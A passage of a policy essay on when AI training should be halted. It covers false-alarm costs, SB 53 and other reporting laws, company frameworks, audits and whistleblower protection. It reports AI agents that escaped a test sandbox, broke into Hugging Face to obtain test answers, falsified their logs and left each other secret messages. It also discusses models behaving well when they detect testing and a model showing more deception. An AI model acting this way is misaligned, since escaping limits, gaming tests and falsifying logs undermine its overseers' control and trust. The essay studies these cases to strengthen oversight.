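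Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that technical teams present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to the board before training resumes. This makes sense after a serious finding, but requiring it after every halt could undermine the rest of the proposal. An employee who stopped work for an hour could leave colleagues with weeks of preparation, and knowing this could deter the employee from calling the contact. If a brief halt reveals no problem, training should resume without a safety case.

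### Expiry, renewal and limits on repeated use

A hold should end automatically unless someone renews it. Otherwise, an official has to declare the model safe, and may prefer to leave the hold in place for fear of blame, just as others prefer not to order one. Automatic expiry also gives the specialists a deadline for their report. A hold could lapse because the person responsible for renewing it was asleep or undecided, so that person needs a deputy and a warning several hours ahead.

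Someone other than the official who ordered the hold should decide whether to renew it, because ending a hold after finding nothing can look like admitting a mistake. That person should start from the evidence gathered during the hold. Suppose the probability of danger was 10 percent at the start, and the specialists would find a real danger four times out of five. If they find nothing, the probability drops to about 2 percent. That is still above the public's threshold of 1 percent, so another 72 hours are justified. If a second, independent inspection also finds nothing, the probability drops to about 0.4 percent and the hold should lapse.

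Without a limit on repeated use, several employees could take turns ordering short holds and stop a model for months. A rule could treat all holds based on the same evidence as one hold. Anyone who wanted another would then need new evidence or the approval required for a renewal. A fixed quota would be riskier, because an official allowed only two holds a year might save the second for a worse danger, or use both and have none left when that danger came. Requiring a second signature after two holds would restrain overuse while still letting officials order more.

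### Scoring alarms and punishing bad faith

An official's judgment is easier to assess from a series of decisions than from a single false alarm. Suppose three officials each receive 200 reports of possible danger, four of which describe a real danger. The first orders very few holds, the second investigates each report and orders a hold when in doubt, and the third orders a hold every time without reading the report.

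| Official | Holds ordered | Real dangers caught | Needless share of holds | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders few holds | 5 | 2 of 4 | 60% | 201 |
| Investigates, then holds when in doubt | 60 | 4 of 4 | 93% | 56 |
| Holds every time, unread | 200 | 4 of 4 | 98% | 196 |

An agency should add up an official's needless holds and missed dangers, weighting each by the harm it does to the public. If it looked only at the share of needless holds, it would promote the official who did the most harm. It also could not tell a careful official from one who never reads the reports if it looked only at missed dangers.

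American tornado warnings show what can happen when forecasters concentrate on avoiding one kind of mistake. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that warning performance changed abruptly in 2012, apparently because forecasters had begun to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. A smaller share of warnings proved false, but forecasters also warned of a smaller share of tornadoes before they touched down, about 50 percent in 2016 compared with 70 percent in 2011. The average lead time of the warnings that did come before touchdown fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes, so the harm was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

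Forecasters in Birmingham, Alabama, cut their false-alarm rate by 31 percent after a deadly tornado outbreak in April 2011, according to the National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many more tornadoes they missed. Forecasters can reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes by learning to read storms better, but if they only demand stronger evidence before warning, they reduce false alarms by missing more tornadoes.

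Scoring works less well for rare dangers, because with only four real dangers in 200 reports, luck could make a good official look bad. An agency could pool several years of decisions and add drills with planted fake dangers. It should also review the rule that officials follow. *Anticipatory action* recommends checking after each risk season whether the decision to act or not was appropriate and timely.

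Institutions should punish officials only for bad faith, such as inventing evidence, hiding evidence that there is no danger, or ordering a hold to delay a rival's project. An official who hides evidence to avoid ordering a hold deserves the same penalty. For an official who is careless but honest, losing the power to order holds on their own is probably enough.

If the people who impose the penalty cannot reliably distinguish bad faith from bad luck, they will also deter reasonable alarms. Suppose the penalty for bad faith is 20 units, and officials mistakenly receive it for one in ten honest false alarms. That adds 2 units to the expected penalty for an honest false alarm, and the official's threshold for ordering an 18-hour hold rises from about 20 to about 37 percent. The accuser should therefore have to prove dishonesty, and the managers whose project was halted should not be the judges.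 Removing every penalty would also be a mistake, because an official with no blame to fear for false alarms would order holds too readily.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Even honest false alarms may do lasting harm if people ignore the next warning. Carnation's siren had gone off by mistake eight times by March 2024. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for residents, but nobody came. But the head of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left it better prepared.

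Larger studies of tornado warnings also disagree. Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a warning and compared their responses with their county's false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that proved false). For each additional percentage point in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 2 percent lower, and the odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing were about 5 percent lower. A county whose ratio was ten points higher would therefore have odds of sheltering about 39 percent lower.

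It is hard to explain how false alarms cause this, because most people did not notice them. When asked to rate how common false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, 65 percent of respondents answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the same pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess the next one. People's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence,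 and many respondents were recalling past tornadoes.

Casualty figures do not depend on people's memories. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that two economists, Simmons and Sutter, found more deaths and injuries where recent false alarms had been more common. Simmons therefore sees merit in fewer false alarms, even if it means missing more storms. But casualty figures do not show what people did when they heard the warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

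LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, analysed the decisions of 354 people in a laboratory task who chose each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost 1,000 dollars of play money and an unsalted freeze cost 5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was at least 20 percent. A computer advised most participants, and LeClerc controlled how often its warnings were wrong by varying the probability at which it recommended salt.

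| Probability at which the computer advised salt | Share of its warnings that were false | Freezing nights it warned of | Decisions that matched the advice, compared with people who got none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 18 of 18 | 5% more |
| 20% | 64% | 16 of 18 | 16% more |
| 30% | 60% | 12 of 18 | 17% more |
| 40% | 53% | 7 of 18 | No difference |

People followed the advice less both when it produced the most false alarms and when it missed the most freezes. Cutting false alarms made no detectable difference between the two middle settings. Telling people the probability of a freeze had more effect, and at the 20 percent setting it raised the extra agreement with the advice from 11 to 20 percent and improved their decisions.

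*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes another game in which people took precautions more often when given probabilities than when given flat recommendations. The flat recommendations were more vulnerable to a loss of trust because they conveyed false certainty. Giving both a probability and a recommendation nearly matched the best features of each. This is a reason for an official ordering a hold to announce a one-in-ten chance of danger rather than announce that the model is dangerous.

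Missed warnings also damage trust, but with a different effect. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which people spent points to protect themselves against extreme seasons. Those whose forecasts gave many false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season.

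The harm of a needless hold can also include the loss of trust. Suppose each needless hold makes people 10 percentage points less likely to act on the next alarm, which has a 10 percent chance of being real. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 99, or about 1 unit. This doubles the harm of a needless hold and raises the public's threshold from 1 to about 2 percent. Under these assumptions, the loss of trust justifies a somewhat higher threshold, but one still far below the official's original 50 percent.

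Famine analysts worry a great deal about false alarms. Before they can classify a country as in famine, they need evidence of extreme hunger, child malnutrition and deaths, and up to 100 analysts may contribute. In *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* (Edwards, 2023), Luca Russo, a senior analyst at the UN's food agency, said the worst mistake is to declare a famine where there is none, because "people will not listen next time". Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET added that the word "famine" draws resources away from other places. But Arif Husain, chief economist of the World Food Programme, wanted a method that takes hours instead of weeks, because surveyors in a war zone may have only hours.

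Both sides could be right if donors paid for early help without waiting for the word "famine". Analysts could then protect the word's credibility by keeping it for cases with strong evidence, while donors released smaller sums on weaker evidence. But a milder label does not release money by itself. In 2021 the analysts introduced an alert called "famine likely" for places where they suspected famine but lacked the data to prove it. When they used it in South Sudan that year, donors responded slowly. Russo thought the label had confused people and wanted to replace it with a declaration of famine that stated which data were missing.

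## What would set off an AI alarm today

Famine analysts have an agreed five-phase scale and decades of harvest and hunger data. AI has neither, and most of its triggers only require a company to write a report. The table lists the main triggers and proposals as of December 2026.

| Source of the trigger | What sets it off | What must follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or very large damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater danger | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
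| New York's RAISE Act | The same | A report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident, usually one that has already done harm | A report, within 2 to 15 days under the code | In force, but the code is voluntary |
| AI companies' own frameworks | A model reaches a stated level of capability | Safeguards, and sometimes a pause | Written by the companies |
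| California's November recommendations | An emergency | The state could order an immediate shutdown | Not yet law |

### What the laws require

SB 53, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

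- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
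- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The report needs only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review it, but the law does not specify what the office should do next and gives it no power to stop a model. The 15-day deadline is also long. If an incident is the first sign of a danger whose probability is 10 percent and doubles weekly, the probability will be about 44 percent when the report is due.

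New York copied the four kinds of incident but shortened the deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its determination. Illinois has also adopted the definition.

New York's law was once stronger. The law firm Cooley's client note *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the version signed in December 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed this ban in March 2026. An earlier text from the New York State Senate had also defined a safety incident by evidence of increased risk, so nobody had to be hurt first. The triggers that would have applied earliest were dropped, as they were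 for American banks.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that all four of the EU AI Act's categories of serious incident require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes a little further by requiring companies that sign it to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it names no condition under which the Commission must do so.

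### A break-in that California did not require anyone to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that tested the state laws' definition. The company had been measuring how well its AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

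Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, which rules out three of the four kinds of reportable incident. For the fourth, Arnold and Llerena consider each part of the definition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every means available to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking, so it was arguably not designed to provoke deception. The hardest part to satisfy is the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk, because a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties. A company would often have to investigate before it could answer such questions, but the purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

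At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That aim is reasonable, but a definition that excludes this incident will exclude most warnings. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A trigger like the one in the running example, which counts attempts to get around access limits, might have fired then.

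Like the official in the running example, a company can excuse its silence about a near miss by pointing to a trigger that has not fired. It can say, correctly, that the law did not require a report. OpenAI did disclose the break-in, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans in September. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which would widen incident reporting and let the state cap the use of AI that designs its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised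 to move quickly on legislation in January.

### Eight criteria tested on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues asked whether escalation rules would catch the incidents they are meant to. They compared AI laws with rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response.

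An assessor applies the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model? If so, the assessor escalates immediately.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
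5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can lead to escalation, an alert that shares information or offers support, or no international response. The researchers worked through ten cases, asking which criterion would have applied and what evidence was available at the time. They also varied the facts to see when the result would change.

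| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images without consent, including of minors | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
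| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
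| Pro-Kremlin websites planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best when an incident had a clear beginning, did serious harm by itself and had an identifiable AI cause, as the espionage case did. The Moltbook case did little harm, but it met the near-miss criterion because criminals could have done much more with the 1.5 million access tokens in the database. In the school shooting case, AI might have given warning of the attack but did not cause it, so the case failed at the first criterion.

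The results for Grok and for psychological harm are less convincing. Gomez and colleagues say both met the severity criterion once many small harms were assessed together. But they also say that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that the framework has no way to combine level 3 harms across categories. These claims are hard to reconcile unless they relied on some judgment that is not in the written criteria.

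The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and applied the criteria. There was no independent list of which incidents deserved escalation, so the test cannot measure the rate of false alarms or missed warnings. The last two incidents also overlap, since they share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The study is more useful for showing where rules fail than for showing that these eight criteria are right.

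### Confirmed harm, single incidents and harms without a beginning

One such breakdown occurs when a law applies only after harm is confirmed. If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer may know within hours, but any injury will happen later, somewhere the developer cannot see. The people who see the injury may not know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues quote SB 53's section on whistleblowers, which also covers theft that leads to property damage. The reporting duty is even narrower because it requires death or bodily injury.

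Assessors can also underrate harm when they judge each incident alone. At the peak, people were using Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but millions together could score 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to a "single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up. European financial firms, by contrast, must group computer failures that share a root cause before deciding whether to report them.

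Some harms have no starting event. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, though the chatbot has not necessarily caused the signs in every case. A trigger based on the mere presence of such harm would fire constantly, and people would soon ignore it.

Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. As an invented example, a regulator might require a review if the share of users with these signs stayed above 0.10 percent for four weeks. At the same number of users, that would be about 710,000 people. The method needs common definitions and continuous data from several companies, and neither exists yet. It also risks treating the initial level of harm as acceptable, so someone would have to justify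 the baseline as well as the tolerance.

They also object to thresholds that nobody can test quickly. Under the EU Act, a developer may have to decide whether an incident breached legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could take lawyers weeks. SB 53's figures of 50 people and a billion dollars are clear but very high. The European rules for financial firms fall between these extremes, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

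### Conditions that call for escalation before harm

The third criterion, covering weapons assistance, escaped weights and loss of control, follows a precedent in public health. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the conditions in this criterion leave little time to intervene and that no single organization can see the whole path from the event to the harm.

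The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met the loss-of-control condition, since the agents reached a network that OpenAI had meant to keep them out of. Applying the list would still take judgment. A chatbot that repeats a textbook fact about a pathogen has not given much help with a weapon, and an agent that opens one forbidden file has not really escaped its developer's control. Without examples of what does and does not meet each condition, companies could report almost nothing or almost everything.

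The study also requires a high probability of severe, irreversible harm before such a condition joins the list. That seems too strict for a report. Suppose a needless report does the public 0.01 units of harm, a hundredth of the harm of a needless 72-hour hold, and a report about a real danger averts the 99 units of harm one time in ten. Reporting is then worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 0.01/(0.01 + 9.9), or about 0.1 percent. The state laws mostly require a report only after proof of harm, even though reporting is the least burdensome step.

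### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies' frameworks come closer to early triggers because they depend on what a model can do, not what it has done. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" in similar fields and adds harmful manipulation. A model at one of these levels needs a safety case before release. Anthropic's thresholds have included the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon.

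These thresholds mostly call for safeguards, with a halt only if the safeguards are not ready. The company itself runs or commissions the tests, decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The certifier therefore belongs to the same organization as the person who stands to lose by acting.

SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. A large developer must publish one and can be fined up to a million dollars for each failure to follow it. But the developer sets its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

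At least one threshold appears to have led to a pause. Fortune (2026) reported in August that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. The threshold may not have been the only reason for the pause, since OpenAI disclosed this weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when another breach would have been especially embarrassing.

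### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic had the best-known commitment to halt. From 2023, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, the company dropped this as a unilateral commitment. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

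Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests had not shown clearly enough whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. The company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it led the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

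Critics reply that a commitment to pause matters most when a company has much to lose by pausing, and that a company which drops the commitment as the danger approaches was never really committed. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organizers cited the February decision, and the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, has warned that many developers are quietly walking back safety commitments.

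In the running example, competition can raise the public's threshold for a pause. Suppose a pause gives less careful rivals an advantage, so that a needless one harms the public by 10 units instead of 1. Suppose also that a pause averts only half the harm of a real danger, because a rival soon builds a similar model. The threshold then rises from 1 percent to 10/(10 + 49.5), or about 17 percent. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a long pause, but not a reason to have no trigger. It is much weaker against a 72-hour hold, because no rival can gain much in that time.

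If every company agreed to pause on the same condition, the argument would weaken further. But each company would need to trust the others' test results, and one that expected its rivals to cheat would still have the same reason to continue.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven months after Anthropic's change, and under the same competitive pressure, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

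It is unclear who made the final decision or whether a written rule required it. Under the 2025 framework, an internal safety group advises and the company's leaders decide. But the framework's main thresholds concern dangerous capabilities rather than a tendency to deceive. The standard that Jain mentioned may have been a firm release requirement or a judgment that managers made after seeing the results. If it was a judgment, the case is better evidence about the people in charge in September than about what the company would do next time.

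OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision seems to have set it back by weeks but left its place in the market intact. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The episode is some evidence that a developer can stop for safety reasons while rivals continue. However, OpenAI only had to postpone a release, which is one of the easier steps to reverse. California's attorney general had also opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, so its managers had unusually strong reasons to fear blame for a missed warning.

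### Whether AI has the makings of a good trigger

A good trigger needs an early indicator that interested parties cannot easily distort and a rule that people still follow when it applies. AI has possible early indicators, but experts disagree about what they mean. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. They also found no clear threshold for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

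That gap remains despite changes since July 2025. SB 53 now requires a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if a reportable incident puts lives in imminent danger, and Gomez and colleagues have proposed loss of developer control as an immediate trigger. California's recommended shutdown power would add the means to respond, but a legislature that adopted it would still have to define an emergency or leave an official to do so under pressure.

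There are also too few past cases to test a threshold for loss of control the way the UN can test one for drought, because there has been no catastrophe to compare with the near misses. Developers own most of the existing data and have the least incentive to report it.

An AI model under test may itself distort the result, a problem that bankers and relief workers do not face in this form. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in testing than in use. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5 percent of harmless ones. If half of the dangerous models it would otherwise catch detect the test and behave well, it catches only 40 percent.

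| | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Models behave normally in the test | 64% | 2.3% |
| Half of those it would catch behave well to pass | 47% | 6.6% |

Because models may recognize when they are being tested, a pass is much less reassuring, but a failure is still strong evidence of a problem and developers should not ignore it. A trigger based on failures can therefore still work, provided that nobody treats the absence of failures as proof of safety.

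### The case for acting on partial indicators

An indicator can be worth acting on even if most of its alarms are false, as long as the response does little harm. Suppose one model in a thousand is dangerous, and an indicator appears in 30 percent of dangerous models and 1 percent of harmless ones. Among 10,000 models, an official who orders a 72-hour hold whenever the indicator appears will stop 3 of the 10 dangerous models and about 100 harmless ones. The needless holds do the public about 100 units of harm, and the other three avert 297. The indicator misses 70 percent of the dangerous models, and about 97 percent of its alarms are false, but the public is better off with it, even if lost trust doubles the harm of each needless hold.

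The calculation depends on an estimate of how often the sign appears in harmless models. If it appeared in 5 percent of them, the loss from needless holds would be about 500 units, and the official should not act on the sign alone. Companies can measure this rate fairly well because they have many apparently harmless models and test runs to examine. They know far less about how often the sign appears in dangerous models.

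*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes a dilemma for policymakers, in which rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The dilemma is much milder for a hold that ends after three days than for legislation, which is hard to repeal. Officials can also match their response to the evidence, with a report for a weak sign, a hold for a stronger one and a long halt only when independent signs agree.

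In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule this out. The company could still release the model, so this was far less disruptive than a pause. The same rule could apply to a short hold. In the Hugging Face case, agents left one another secret messages, falsified logs and got around their access limits. Any of this would have justified stopping the test for three days to find out why it was happening, even though none of it proved that a catastrophe was coming.

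## Who would decide on an AI emergency, and what protects them

Someone at OpenAI would have had to order that three-day stop. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company ignored employees' security concerns months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In emails the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

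An American employee whose managers ignore a warning can take it to other people, but most of them have no power to stop a model. The table shows the path of a warning from the employee to the president.

| Who | Power to halt a model | Who might blame them for a needless halt | Who might blame them for waiting | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Usually none | Managers and colleagues | Few people, unless a record shows what the employee knew | SB 53, for some safety staff |
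| Managers and directors | Full power over their own models | Investors and customers | Victims, regulators and investors | The business judgment rule, if they informed themselves |
| Outside auditor | None | The company that pays the auditor | Anyone who relied on the audit | Nothing specific in the White House accord |
| Presidential task force | None | AI companies and the president | Congress and the press | Broad immunity from damages |
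| President | None that clearly applies | Voters and investors | Voters | Absolute immunity from damages for official acts |

### Which employees SB 53 protects

SB 53, the California law that requires incident reports, also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

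An employee who raises a false alarm keeps this protection only if they had reasonable cause to believe the danger was real. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Many people who might notice a danger have no such protection. Contractors do not qualify, and neither does an engineer on a product team who sees a model falsifying its logs. California's general whistleblower law would help that engineer only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law. Safety staff may also struggle to show that a danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. They could probably more easily show that a large developer has departed from its own published framework, which is itself a violation of SB 53. The law's list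 of protected recipients leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports.

The European Union protects a wider group. Its whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It also lets them go public if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But it covers only reports of breaches of EU law, so it may not help someone who sees a danger that involves no breach.

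Protection from retaliation would not have made OpenAI's executives listen. SB 53 tries to address this by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response, and brief officers and directors every quarter. This schedule is slow for an emergency. If the probability of danger was 10 percent when an employee reported it and doubled every week, it would reach 80 percent in three weeks, before the first monthly update was due.

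### The White House accord and company boards

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

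*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

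The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
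| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before any minimum standards exist, and each company could end up writing its own. The auditors have no deadline. The commitments remain voluntary, and the accord carries no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

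Directors might still have a legal reason to take the board committee seriously. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the manufacturer's directors because the board had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety. Directors of an AI company who received an auditor's warning and did nothing would struggle to claim they didn't know. If they considered the warning and recorded why they were waiting, the business judgment rule would probably protect them.

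Victims can add to the pressure by suing. In a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Liability for a missed warning makes a company more willing to raise the alarm, but it can also discourage managers from writing down what worries them.

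### What METR found in Anthropic's records

A review published on 20 October 2026 shows some of what outside auditors could add. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training, so the conclusion might not hold for the next, more capable model.

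METR was much more critical of the evidence. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

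This supports giving an independent reviewer the full record while keeping some of it from the public. Anyone who had read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring, and METR could correct that impression without publishing the examples. However, the review appeared about three months after the date it assessed. An audit that slow can show whether a company would notice a danger, but it is too late to help anyone decide on a 72-hour hold.

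METR could not make Anthropic change anything. The accord doesn't give auditors that power either, and it doesn't require them to tell the government what they find. The company chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the contract after raising a false alarm.

American auditors of company accounts have a better arrangement. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds serious lawbreaking that managers will not correct must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the commission the report within another business day, and nobody can privately sue the auditor over what the report says. This is a narrow form of asymmetric protection, because the immunity covers auditors who report but not those who stay silent. Congress could give AI auditors a similar duty and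 immunity, triggered by danger to the public instead of lawbreaking.

### The president's task force

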